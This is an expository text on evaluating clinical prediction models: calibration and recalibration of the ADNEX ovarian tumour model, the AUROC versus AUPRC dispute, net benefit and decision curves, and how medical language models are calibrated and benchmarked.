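A slope below 1 means that the predicted risks are too extreme, which is typical of an overfitted model. The slope doesn't show whether risks are too high or too low overall. If a model halved every patient's true odds, its slope would still be 1. Researchers therefore report the slope alongside the O:E ratio or the calibration intercept, which is the value of a when they fix b at 1. Even an ideal intercept and slope don't guarantee moderate calibration, since predictions may be too high in the middle of the range and too low at both ends.

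A calibration plot would show that pattern. It has predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed share of patients with the condition on the vertical axis, so perfect predictions lie on the diagonal. Analysts either sort patients into groups, often tenths, or draw a smooth curve. Grouping can combine patients with quite different risks, and any plot from a small sample may be mostly noise. A plot of all patients also can't show the menopause problem above.

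Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces a grouped plot to one number. For each group, the analyst takes the gap between the average predicted risk and the observed share, ignoring its sign, and then averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = sum over groups of (patients in group ÷ all patients) × |observed share − average predicted risk|

An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.09 means that predicted risks differ from observed rates by nine percentage points on average, but it doesn't show whether the predictions are too high or too low. The value also depends on how the analyst groups the predictions. Because gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out, chance alone gives even a perfectly calibrated model an ECE above zero, especially in a small study.

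The Brier score is the average of (predicted risk − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for patients with the condition and 0 for the rest. A woman with cancer contributes a squared error of 0.04 if her predicted risk was 80%, and 0.81 if it was 10%. Lower scores are better. The score reflects both discrimination and calibration, so a poor score could be due to either. It also depends on prevalence. Giving everyone the average risk scores 0.25 when half the patients are ill but about 0.02 when 2% are, so a score of 0.02 for a rare disease may mean that the model does no better than that.

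### Recalibrating ADNEX

ADNEX ranked the 894 women well, with a 95% confidence interval for the AUROC of 0.894 to 0.927, but the risks it predicted were too low. The ratio of observed to expected cancers (O:E) was 1.23 (1.17 to 1.29), with 434 cancers observed and about 353 predicted. The calibration slope of 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05) suggests that the spread of predicted risks was about right. The calibration curve lay almost entirely above the diagonal, so ADNEX underestimated risk across nearly the whole range, which is one of the easier faults to correct.

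Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX's risk estimates by logistic recalibration, which uses a and b from the slope equation to convert each old risk into a new one. Because the slope was close to 1, this roughly multiplied each woman's estimated odds of cancer by 2.25. A risk of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) becomes 20% (odds of 1 to 4), and a risk of 30% becomes about 49%.

| Measure | Ideal value | Before | After |
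|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1 | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| O:E ratio | 1 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0 | 0.133 | 0.118 |

The conversion keeps all the women in the same order, so the AUROC could not change, and the improvement in the Brier score comes entirely from calibration. Better ranking would need new information, such as another blood test.

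After recalibration, accuracy at the 10% threshold fell from 79% to 69%, because women whose original estimated risk was only about 5% now counted as high risk, and many of them had benign tumours. Van Calster and colleagues use this result to explain why they distrust accuracy. They call a measure "proper" if, on average, no wrong set of probabilities can score better than the correct ones. The Brier score is proper, but accuracy at a 10% threshold is not, so a model can score higher on it by giving patients the wrong risks.

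Van Calster and colleagues appear to have tested the recalibrated model on the same 894 women they used to recalibrate it, which would guarantee the perfect O:E ratio and slope. Recalibration required estimating only two numbers from these women's data, so the Brier score is probably close to accurate, but only a test on new patients could show how well the recalibrated model works.

### The dispute over rare conditions

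Many researchers consider AUROC misleading when a condition is rare, because it can stay high while most alarms are false. They prefer measures based on precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity). Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that readers of a ROC plot tend to misjudge a model in such cases, because a high specificity looks more reassuring than it is.

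A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, which makes frequent false alarms visible. The area under it, AUPRC, is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) reports average precision alongside AUROC because average precision describes the highest-ranked patients, who matter most when few patients have the complication.

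Critics reply that precision changes with prevalence even when the model stays the same. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated classifiers of fixed skill on 10,000 cases and varied the share of positives from 1% to 50%. AUROC stayed the same, but AUPRC changed drastically. At the same point on the ROC curve, precision was 0.87 when 10% of cases were positive and 0.39 when 1% were. A hospital therefore can't tell from two AUPRC values whether one model is better or was just tested where the disease is more common.

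McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out exactly how the two measures differ. If we set a threshold at the score of each patient who has the condition and average the results,

AUROC = 1 − average of false positive rate

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of (false positive rate ÷ share of patients flagged)

AUPRC divides false positives by the share of patients the model flags. That share is small at a high threshold, so false positives near the top of the ranking count for more. Correcting the order of two neighbouring patients who are ranked wrongly always raises AUROC by the same amount, but it raises AUPRC more if the pair is near the top.

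Whether to use AUPRC depends on the task, not only on how rare the outcome is. In cancer screening, the worst mistakes are cancers with low scores, which AUPRC weights least. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false positives are very expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, as in choosing a few molecules for costly laboratory tests.

AUPRC can favour groups in which the condition is more common. In simulations where 5% of one group and 1% of the other had the condition, selecting changes by AUPRC mainly helped the 5% group. In the more realistic simulation, it made the ranking worse for the 1% group. The effect was milder in real datasets, and results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence.

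Van Calster and colleagues object that AUPRC mixes ranking with a judgement about which errors matter. It does not directly count true negatives, even though sparing a woman with a benign tumour extensive surgery is a benefit of the model. They would measure ranking with AUROC and weigh the harms of errors separately, with a measure such as net benefit. They reject partial AUROC, which covers only part of the curve, for the same reason. Richardson and colleagues suggest it for studying the highest-ranked patients.

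Supporters and critics of AUPRC agree that a model with a high AUROC can produce mostly false alarms. The critics have the stronger argument about comparing models, because AUPRC changes with the test population and its weighting of errors is hidden. But the supporters are right that AUROC doesn't tell clinicians what proportion of alarms will be false. The most direct remedy is to report the positive predictive value at the threshold and prevalence of the clinic that will use the model, which neither AUROC nor AUPRC provides.

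AUPRC also has practical drawbacks. *Resolving power* (2023) reports that estimates are imprecise in small samples and when the condition is very rare. Ten programs for calculating AUPRC, used in more than 3,000 published studies, ranked the same classifiers differently, according to *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*.

### Why no AUROC is high enough

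Papers often describe an AUROC above 0.7 as acceptable, above 0.8 as good and above 0.9 as excellent. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, found no scientific basis for these labels. They extracted 306,888 AUROC values from PubMed abstracts and found more values than expected just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and fewer just below. Most likely, some researchers reanalysed their data or chose among several models to get a value above the next threshold.

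AUROC can rank the less useful of two well-calibrated models higher, because it ignores the harm of each kind of error. In an example from Van Calster (2020), the model with the lower AUROC was the better guide at a 20% threshold. It found almost as many of the ill patients (96.7% against 97.0%) and correctly cleared more of the healthy ones (26.4% against 19.1%).

AUROC also depends on which patients a model is tested on. Patients who resemble one another are harder to rank by risk, so the same model scores lower among them. When researchers tested 104 cardiovascular models on new patients, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* attributes about a third of that drop to the new patients being more alike.

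A high AUROC may even come from something other than the disease. The same article describes a model that predicted hip fractures from X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched patients on factors such as scanner type and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing.

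### New hospitals and later years

Calibration usually worsens more than discrimination when a model moves to another hospital or remains in use for years. If better anaesthesia halves every patient's risk of dying in surgery, the model still ranks patients as well as before, but every risk it predicts is now twice what it should be.

The calibration of EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, worsened over time. In records of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% between 2001 and 2011, while average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, partly because surgeons were operating on patients whose records indicated higher risk. The ratio of observed to expected deaths (O:E) therefore fell from 0.73 to 0.37, but the AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

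Differences between places can be just as large. Researchers tested a model of death from COVID-19 on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. They estimated that in a new group its AUROC would usually be between 0.63 and 0.87, but its O:E ratio could be from 0.23 to 1.89. The model might predict about four times as many deaths as occurred in one hospital, and about half as many as occurred in another.

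Differences in prevalence are one cause of miscalibration. A model developed at a university hospital, which sees more serious cases, will often overestimate risk at a smaller hospital. But prevalence doesn't always predict the direction of the error. In the 2019 article, Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease developed at centres where 31% of patients had the disease. In Innsbruck, where 44% had it, the model overestimated risk, although the difference in prevalence alone would have made it underestimate risk. Its predictions were also too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.63. Other causes include overfitting and differences in how hospitals measure or record the same thing.

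A model can also become less well calibrated because it helps doctors treat patients. If doctors give extra care to high-risk patients and prevent some deaths, fewer will die than the model predicted. More worryingly, if a model wrongly gives some patients a poor prognosis and they die because doctors withhold treatment, its predictions will look accurate. This is why van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues warn that a model can remain well calibrated after deployment and still be useless, or even harmful, for decisions.

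To recalibrate a model, a hospital needs data on its own recent patients with known outcomes. The more patients it has, the more of the model it can safely change. The smallest correction shifts the average predicted risk up or down, logistic recalibration also adjusts the spread of predicted risks, and refitting the whole model requires a large sample. A common suggestion for drawing a reliable calibration curve is to use at least 200 patients with the condition and 200 without. If the condition affects 2% of patients, this requires data on about 10,000 people.

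Too little follow-up time can be a harder limit on checking a model than too few patients. To check a ten-year risk directly, a clinic has to use patients it saw at least ten years ago, whose care may have differed from today's. Any correction will also go out of date, so hospitals need to keep monitoring the model. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of heart surgery models, notes that the developers of the American STS scores re-estimate them periodically for this reason.

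### The confidence of medical language models

A language model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Researchers obtain the confidence either by asking the model how sure it is or from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. The survey *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering* (2025) describes how they then compare this confidence with the share of correct answers, often using expected calibration error (ECE), or check whether the model declines questions it can't answer.

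Equally accurate models can differ widely in calibration. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about patients' records. Llama-3.1-70B was right 95.7% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B 95.0%, but their expected calibration errors (ECEs) were 0.123 and 0.039. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma, was about as accurate as the general version but much worse calibrated. In the group of answers where confidence and accuracy differed most, the gap was 71 percentage points for MedGemma and 28 for Gemma, though such a group may contain very few answers.

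A low ECE can also make a model that is nearly always right look better than it is. If the model is correct 95% of the time and reports 95% confidence for every answer, its ECE is zero, but a doctor can't tell from the confidence scores which answers are more likely to be wrong. Risk models can likewise be well calibrated but discriminate poorly.

Models seem to be less well calibrated on questions about medical images. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested three families of open models that read both images and text. All were overconfident, and larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones.

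*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports almost the opposite for most of its dementia and depression cases. The model usually answered every case in a set correctly, but its average confidence was only 75% to 85%. The exception was a set of cases with signs of moderate Alzheimer's disease and conflicting signs of depression, where it gave four correct answers out of nine (44%) and was 73% confident. With so few answers, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 14% to 79%, so it may not have been overconfident.

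Differences in difficulty may explain much of the disagreement. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial models on a range of mostly non-medical tasks. The models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. If medical questions follow the same pattern, good calibration on easy exam questions is weak evidence of good calibration on the difficult cases where a doctor is most likely to want a second opinion.

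*OmniMed-Jev* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that a medical model's reported certainty carries little information about whether it is right. It attributes this to training models to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, which raises accuracy but inflates confidence. The Finnish results suggest that this conclusion is too sweeping, since some models' probabilities were close to their actual accuracy. But they also show that a hospital can't infer good calibration from a model's accuracy or medical training, and would have to test the exact model it plans to use on questions like the hospital's own.

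## Clinical utility and net benefit

A system has clinical utility if using it leads to better decisions. Good discrimination and calibration make better decisions possible, but they don't determine what a doctor should do. Even if ADNEX correctly estimates a 12% risk that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant, her surgeon still has to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. The choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

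### What a decision threshold means

Let B be the benefit of advanced surgery for a woman with cancer and H its harm for a woman without cancer, each compared with conservative surgery. For a woman whose risk is p, advanced surgery does more good than harm on average if

p × B > (1 − p) × H

The decision threshold t is the risk at which the two sides are equal, so

t ÷ (1 − t) = H ÷ B

At a threshold of 10%, the harm of a needless operation is one ninth of the benefit of a necessary one, so surgeons would accept up to nine needless operations for each necessary one. At 5% they would accept up to 19, and at 40% only three for every two necessary ones. The same reasoning applies to patients' choices. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (2008), a man would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer was at least 20%, so he must consider a missed cancer four times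 as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

Evidence about a treatment can help set the threshold. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. Among 100 patients with a 10% risk, the drug prevents one heart attack and causes one side effect, so 10% is the lowest risk that could justify it. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

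Many researchers pick the threshold that maximises a statistic such as the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one). Van Calster and colleagues object that this treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important and implies that the best threshold equals the prevalence. The prevalence in the ADNEX data is 49%, and surgeons using that as their threshold would accept only about one needless operation for each necessary one.

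### The formula

Accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a measure that weighs them by the threshold and needs only the data on which researchers test the model:

Net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and n is the number of patients. *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve* describes Vickers and Elkin's example, which was surgery for prostate cancer. The surgeon must decide whether to remove the seminal vesicles, two glands near the prostate, before a pathologist can tell whether the cancer has invaded them. Preserving their tips helps prevent incontinence, but the cancer may return if it has already spread there.

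For ADNEX at a threshold of 10%, each false positive counts as one ninth of a true positive:

414/894 − 164/894 × 1/9 = 0.463 − 0.020 = 0.443

Using the model therefore has the same net benefit as finding 44 cancers in every 100 women with no false alarms. The highest possible net benefit is the prevalence, 0.485, which would require finding every cancer with no false alarms.

A model also has to do better than the simple policies available without it. Giving no one advanced surgery has a net benefit of zero. Giving it to everyone finds all 434 cancers at the price of 460 needless operations:

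434/894 − 460/894 × 1/9 = 0.485 − 0.057 = 0.428

ADNEX's net benefit is 0.014 higher than that of advanced surgery for everyone, equivalent to about 1.4 extra true positives per 100 women. Among 894 women, ADNEX spares 296 a needless operation but misses 20 cancers. Each missed cancer counts as much as nine needless operations, so the net saving is 116 operations, or 13 per 100 women.

In the invented example, software that returns "no disease" for everyone has a misleading accuracy of 98%, but its net benefit is zero. The working system has a net benefit of 0.007 at a 10% threshold, equivalent to seven true positives per 1,000 patients.

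With prognostic models, researchers may not know which patients are true positives, because some leave the study or die of something else before the ten-year follow-up ends. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) estimates the number of true positives instead. It estimates the share of flagged patients who would develop the condition, allowing for deaths from other causes, and multiplies that share by the number flagged.

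### ADNEX before and after recalibration

Recalibration raised ADNEX's risk estimates, so more women reached the 10% threshold. Van Calster and colleagues report a sensitivity of 98.4% and a specificity of 41.5% after recalibration. At those rates, the model detected 427 of 434 cancers and put 191 of the 460 women with benign tumours below the threshold.

| At a 10% threshold | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
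| True positives | 414 | 427 |
| False positives | 164 | 269 |
| False negatives | 20 | 7 |
| True negatives | 296 | 191 |
| Accuracy | 79.4% | 69.1% |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

The recalibrated model finds 13 more cancers and raises 105 more false alarms, or about eight for each extra cancer. Surgeons would accept nine, so net benefit rises slightly. Accuracy drops by ten percentage points because it gives a missed cancer and a false alarm equal weight.

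The gain in net benefit is equivalent to finding little more than one extra cancer among the 894 women, which is too small to safely conclude that recalibration improved decisions at this threshold. But a hospital that compared the two versions by accuracy would wrongly conclude that recalibration had made the model much worse, and would choose the version that misses nearly three times as many cancers.

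### Proper measures

Accuracy at a 10% threshold is not a proper measure, because wrong probabilities can score better on it than the correct ones. Van Calster and colleagues measured this difference in a simulation of 2,000 datasets, each with 1,000 patients, about 30% of whom had the condition. They scored the true risks and several distorted versions at the 10% threshold. In three of these versions, they pushed every risk below some cut-off towards 0% and every risk above it towards 100%.

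| Risks used | Accuracy | F1 | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risks | 40.8% | 0.500 | 0.231 |
| Pushed apart at 50% | 73.7% | 0.437 | 0.096 |
| Pushed apart at the prevalence | 67.8% | 0.563 | 0.183 |
| Pushed apart at 10% | 40.8% | 0.500 | 0.231 |

Pushing the risks apart at 50% gives by far the highest accuracy but the lowest net benefit. Treating everyone would have a net benefit of about 0.227, so a clinic would do much better to do that than to use this model. A patient with a 30% risk, for example, is probably healthy, so a model that wrongly puts her below the 10% treatment threshold will be "right" seven times in ten, even though she should be treated. This mistake raises expected accuracy for every patient whose true risk is between 10% and 50%. Accuracy would be a fair test only at a threshold of 50%, where a missed case and a false alarm do equal harm.

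F1, a popular measure in machine learning, combines positive predictive value and sensitivity:

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 also ignores the trade-off implied by the decision threshold, and it omits true negatives. In the simulation, risks pushed away from the prevalence in both directions had a higher F1 than the true risks but a lower net benefit. For ADNEX, F1 fell from 0.818 to 0.756 after recalibration.

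Net benefit is a proper measure, but it can miss poor calibration. The risks pushed apart at 10% have the same net benefit as the true risks because every patient stays on the same side of the threshold, yet their expected calibration error is 0.470, compared with 0.033 for the true risks. A doctor who gave patients the altered risks would badly mislead them. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend reporting net benefit together with AUROC, a calibration plot and a plot of the predicted risks in patients with and without the condition.

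### How to read a decision curve

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold for the model, for treating everyone and for treating no one. At any given threshold, the highest line is the best policy. The guide by Vickers and colleagues uses the example of men with a raised level of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer, of whom 10% have a high-grade cancer that needs early treatment. A second test flags 40% of the men with high-grade cancer and clears 90% of the others. The formula gives these values:

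| Threshold | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy if the test is positive | Biopsy no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.082 | 0.038 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.000 | 0.030 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.125 | 0.018 | 0 |

Doctors who are very worried about missing a cancer have a low threshold and should biopsy everyone. As the threshold rises, unnecessary biopsies count for more, and the net benefit of biopsying everyone falls steeply, reaching zero where the threshold equals the prevalence. In the guide's example, a prediction model with an AUROC of 0.79 is the best option at every threshold above 2% or 3%. At a threshold of 10%, using the model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing any high-grade cancers.

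*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a simpler way to see where the lines cross. A model or test beats treating no one if the share of flagged patients who have the condition is above the threshold, and it beats treating everyone if the share of cleared patients who have it is below the threshold. In the table's example, 31% of men with a positive test and 7% of men with a negative test have high-grade cancer, so the test is the best of the three policies at thresholds between 7% and 31%.

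These two conditions also show how poor calibration can make a model harmful. If a model overestimates risk, it flags many low-risk patients, and the share of flagged patients who are ill may fall below the threshold. Doctors would then do better to treat no one. If it underestimates risk, the share of cleared patients who are ill may rise above the threshold, and treating everyone would be better. ADNEX underestimated risk but remained useful, because only 6.3% of the women it cleared had cancer, which was below the 10% threshold.

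*Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparison of two prostate cancer models in men with raised PSA. The model with the higher AUROC (0.67 versus 0.61) was the one with calibration problems. The decision curve showed that the choice between them hardly mattered, because neither had a higher net benefit than biopsying every man unless the risk threshold for biopsy was above 30%. Few men would want to put off a biopsy until their risk was that high.

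Only thresholds that a sensible doctor or patient might hold are relevant. For ADNEX that range is 5% to 40%, and the model beat both simple policies throughout. The threshold has to come from the harms and benefits of treatment, before anyone looks at the curve. A common mistake is to use the curve to choose it, for example by advising patients to accept treatment if their risk is above 30% because the model looks best there.

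### Expected cost

Some researchers count the cost of errors instead of the benefit of correct decisions:

Expected cost = FN/n × cost of a false negative + FP/n × cost of a false positive

With a cost of 9 for a false negative and 1 for a false positive, ADNEX at a 10% threshold has an expected cost of (20 × 9 + 164)/894 = 0.385 before recalibration and 0.371 after it. When researchers set the threshold from the cost ratio, as here, the model with the lower expected cost always has the higher net benefit.

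Researchers who use expected cost usually search the data for the cut-off that minimises it. Van Calster and colleagues found this cut-off at 6% for the original ADNEX model and 15% for the recalibrated one. The minimum expected cost was 0.355 for both, because recalibration does not change how the model ranks patients. Expected cost therefore measures what a model could achieve with an ideal cut-off, while net benefit measures what happens if doctors act on its probabilities as given. Doctors at a new hospital would not know the ideal cut-off until they had collected their own data.

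*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) connects the two approaches by suggesting that decision curves include a line showing the highest net benefit the model could reach through recalibration alone. For ADNEX at the 10% threshold, the minimum cost of 0.355 corresponds to a net benefit of 0.446, only 0.003 above the original model's. In the paper's own simulated example, this difference was large at thresholds between 10% and 60%, so recalibration would have been well worth doing.

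### Limited staff and beds

The formula assumes that every patient above the threshold can have the intervention. Suppose the clinic in the invented example can follow up only 290 of the 1,160 patients its system flags. If the system does not rank them, staff would have to choose at random and could expect to reach 45 of the 180 true positives. Net benefit would fall by three quarters, from 0.007 to 0.002.

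*Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) gives formulas for calculating "realized net benefit", the benefit that remains when resources are limited, before a hospital starts using a model. In one example, an intensive care unit has only three free beds. The hospital can recover some of the lost benefit if it can convert surgical beds for very high-risk patients. But giving a converted bed to someone who doesn't need it does more harm, so false positives are penalized more heavily.

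Good ranking matters more when places are scarce, because staff work down the list until they run out of time. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* compared two models, with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.73, for choosing which patients should get help to prevent readmission. The provider saw about the same number of patients with either model, but the model with the higher AUROC directed visits to many more patients who were likely to be readmitted, and its expected savings were significantly higher.

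But the patients at highest risk aren't always those whom treatment would help most. *Optimal regimes with limited resources* (2024) estimated survival under different rules for admission to intensive care. When beds were realistically scarce, admitting patients in order of their risk scores led to lower estimated survival than the best rule it found. Some patients may be too ill to benefit, and admission may even harm others. Under one priority rule, an estimated 14.1 of 20 patients would survive for 90 days with five beds available, compared with 13.3 if all 20 were admitted. Net benefit can't reveal this problem because it gives every true positive the same value.

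### Who sets the threshold

For ADNEX, discussions with clinicians from different countries produced a range of risk thresholds from 5% to 40%. A clinician who chose 5% would accept 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, while one who chose 40% would accept only 1.5. This disagreement had little effect on the conclusion because the model was better than both simple policies across the whole range. If the lines had crossed within the range, the conclusion would have depended on which clinicians the researchers asked.

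Defenders of net benefit reply that no one can use a model without a threshold. A model can't help anyone decide on a biopsy if nobody knows whether a 40% risk of cancer is high or low. This is a good answer to those who prefer accuracy, because accuracy implicitly uses a threshold of 50%. But it doesn't show that the chosen range of thresholds is right, and Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary if the threshold isn't based on the harms and benefits of the treatment. Women who face the operation might also choose a different range from the clinicians who perform it.

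### Patients with different priorities

A man with young children may want a biopsy at a much lower risk than an older man who dislikes invasive procedures. According to the guide, researchers don't need to know each patient's threshold. If the model has the highest net benefit across the whole reasonable range, doctors can use it for everyone. If it is best in only part of the range, its benefit is unproven or limited to patients with certain preferences.

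Averaging net benefit across thresholds can be a misleading way to settle such mixed results. *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve* proposes a weighted average of this kind, but net benefit always counts a true positive as one, and Millard and colleagues point out that its real value often changes with the threshold. In prostate screening, older men may have higher thresholds partly because they have fewer years of life to gain from finding a cancer. A true positive at a high threshold is then worth less than one at a low threshold, and a simple average would overstate its value. Millard and colleagues recommend working out the costs for the particular situation, which requires much of the information that decision curves were designed to do without.

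Some models guide a continuum of decisions rather than a single yes-or-no choice. Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2024) propose a version of net benefit for these models in *The continuous net benefit*.

### Small differences

Differences in net benefit are often in the second or third decimal place, and few clinicians have an intuitive sense of what they mean. In heart surgery, *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* reports that machine learning had only a modest advantage over the established score in a comparison using a large national database.

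A model must improve decisions enough to justify the effort of collecting its data and running it. Classical decision theory ignores this effort and treats any improvement as worthwhile, however small. In their original paper, Vickers and Elkin proposed asking doctors how many patients they would be willing to test to find one case if the test were perfect, then subtracting one divided by that number from the net benefit. If the answer for ADNEX were 50, the correction would be 0.02. This exceeds the model's 0.014 advantage over giving everyone advanced surgery, so the model would not be worth using.

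A less formal approach is to ask whether avoiding 13 needless operations is worth assessing 100 women. It probably is if the assessment uses an ultrasound scan and blood test that the women would have anyway. If the result is still unclear, the guide suggests a full decision analysis that lists the benefits, harms and costs separately.

### The dispute over confidence intervals

Statisticians disagree about whether net benefit should have confidence intervals. Vickers and colleagues (2023) argue that intervals and significance tests do more harm than good. They compare choosing a model to choosing between two buses to the station, one of which is on time for 70% of trips and the other for 67%. A traveller should take the more punctual bus even if the difference isn't statistically significant, because waiting for more data would mean missing the train.

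They also calculate how large a study would need to be to show a statistically significant difference in net benefit. In a hypothetical study of 600 men, a well-calibrated prostate model has a net benefit of 0.167 at a 10% threshold, compared with 0.157 for biopsying everyone. The difference is equivalent to sparing nine men in every 100 a biopsy, but the p value is 0.058. To have a reasonable chance of a significant result, a study would need four or five times as many men at that threshold, about 12,000 at a threshold of 7.5%, and more than 250,000 at 5%.

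Kerr, Marsh and Janes, by contrast, argue in an editorial quoted by Vickers and colleagues that policy makers need some measure of uncertainty, especially if the current policy is to treat no one. Hoessly also advises showing uncertainty. The sceptics' own practice has varied. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, by the inventors of the method and others, offered a way to calculate confidence intervals, and Van Calster and colleagues report them for ADNEX but note that they contradict the principles of decision analysis.

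The bus comparison works well for a doctor who has to choose today between available options, but less well for a hospital deciding whether to buy software. The hospital can keep its present policy while someone collects more data, and switching takes money and staff time. The published estimate may also be too high if the developers tried several models and reported the best. Vickers and colleagues accept that more validation is necessary when the interval includes substantial harm. They prefer to express the uncertainty as the probability that the model is the best option, or as the expected value of further research. Either would be more useful to a hospital than a p value, though methods for the second are still under development.

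### Clinicians who do not follow the model

Net benefit calculated from stored data assumes that clinicians act on every result. For ADNEX, this means assuming that all 414 women with true-positive results had advanced surgery and that none of the 296 with true-negative results did.

Small departures from this assumption can cancel the benefit. If surgeons overrode high-risk results at random and performed the conservative operation instead, the model's net benefit would fall in proportion to the share they overrode. Following 90% of the high-risk results would give a net benefit of 0.398, which is worse than the 0.428 from performing advanced surgery on everyone. Surgeons would have to follow about 97% of them for the model to do better than that policy.

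Overrides in the opposite direction reduce net benefit less at this threshold. If cautious surgeons performed advanced surgery on some women whose ADNEX risk was below the threshold, again chosen at random, net benefit would fall towards 0.428 but no lower. Real surgeons don't override at random, and one with information the model lacks may do better than the model alone. We can't tell from stored records which overrides would help.

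## What tests of medical language models measure

A risk model such as ADNEX produces one kind of output for one decision, and researchers can check that output against what surgeons later find. A language model, by contrast, writes free text, and a hospital may use the same model to suggest diagnoses, draft letters and assign billing codes. Many of these tasks, such as replying to a patient, have no single right answer. Testers therefore have to choose which tasks to include, what counts as a good answer and who will judge it.

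### Exam questions

Researchers first tested medical language models with medical exams, and many still do. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on these models relied on public benchmarks made from exam questions. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. The most popular medical benchmark, MedQA, uses questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each item has a short description of a patient, a question and several possible answers, and software compares the model's choice with the answer key.

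Even this simple check can mark a right answer wrong. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) found that models sometimes lost the mark because they wrote a paragraph where the software expected a letter.

The best models now answer almost every standard question correctly. OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, announced a perfect score on the US licensing exam in 2025 (Kucharski, *Benchmark bickering*). In November 2026, Zhao, Yang and colleagues gave ten models 319 multiple-choice questions about clinical guidelines (*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*). The weakest model got 311 right and the strongest 318, a gap too small to rank them. Harder exams still separate models. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, the average score in Medmarks was about 24%, although that average includes many small models.

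### Rubrics written by physicians

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test open-ended answers. Each item is a conversation about health, and the model writes the next reply. Physicians wrote a rubric, or list of criteria, for each conversation, which might require a particular fact or forbid technical jargon. GPT-4.1, another language model, grades the reply against each criterion, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). The score is the number of points earned divided by the maximum possible. The benchmark has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, according to the National Law Review's *HealthBench*, or about ten criteria per conversation.

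Rubrics can subtract points for harmful content, but a total score can still hide a dangerous answer. Suppose a rubric for a parent's question about a baby's fever gives 10 points for advising urgent care, 6 for asking the baby's age and 4 for plain language, and subtracts 8 for recommending aspirin, which can seriously harm children. A reply that advises urgent care in plain language but recommends aspirin earns 6 of 20 points, or 30%, the same score as a reply that only asks the baby's age, in technical language. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem in their rubrics by giving no points for an item if the answer contains a safety-critical error.

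In 2025, OpenAI reported HealthBench scores of 32% for GPT-4o and 60% for o3. A harder successor, HealthBench Professional, followed in April 2026. It covers clinicians' use of ChatGPT for questions about a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. At least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric, according to the paper that introduced the benchmark.

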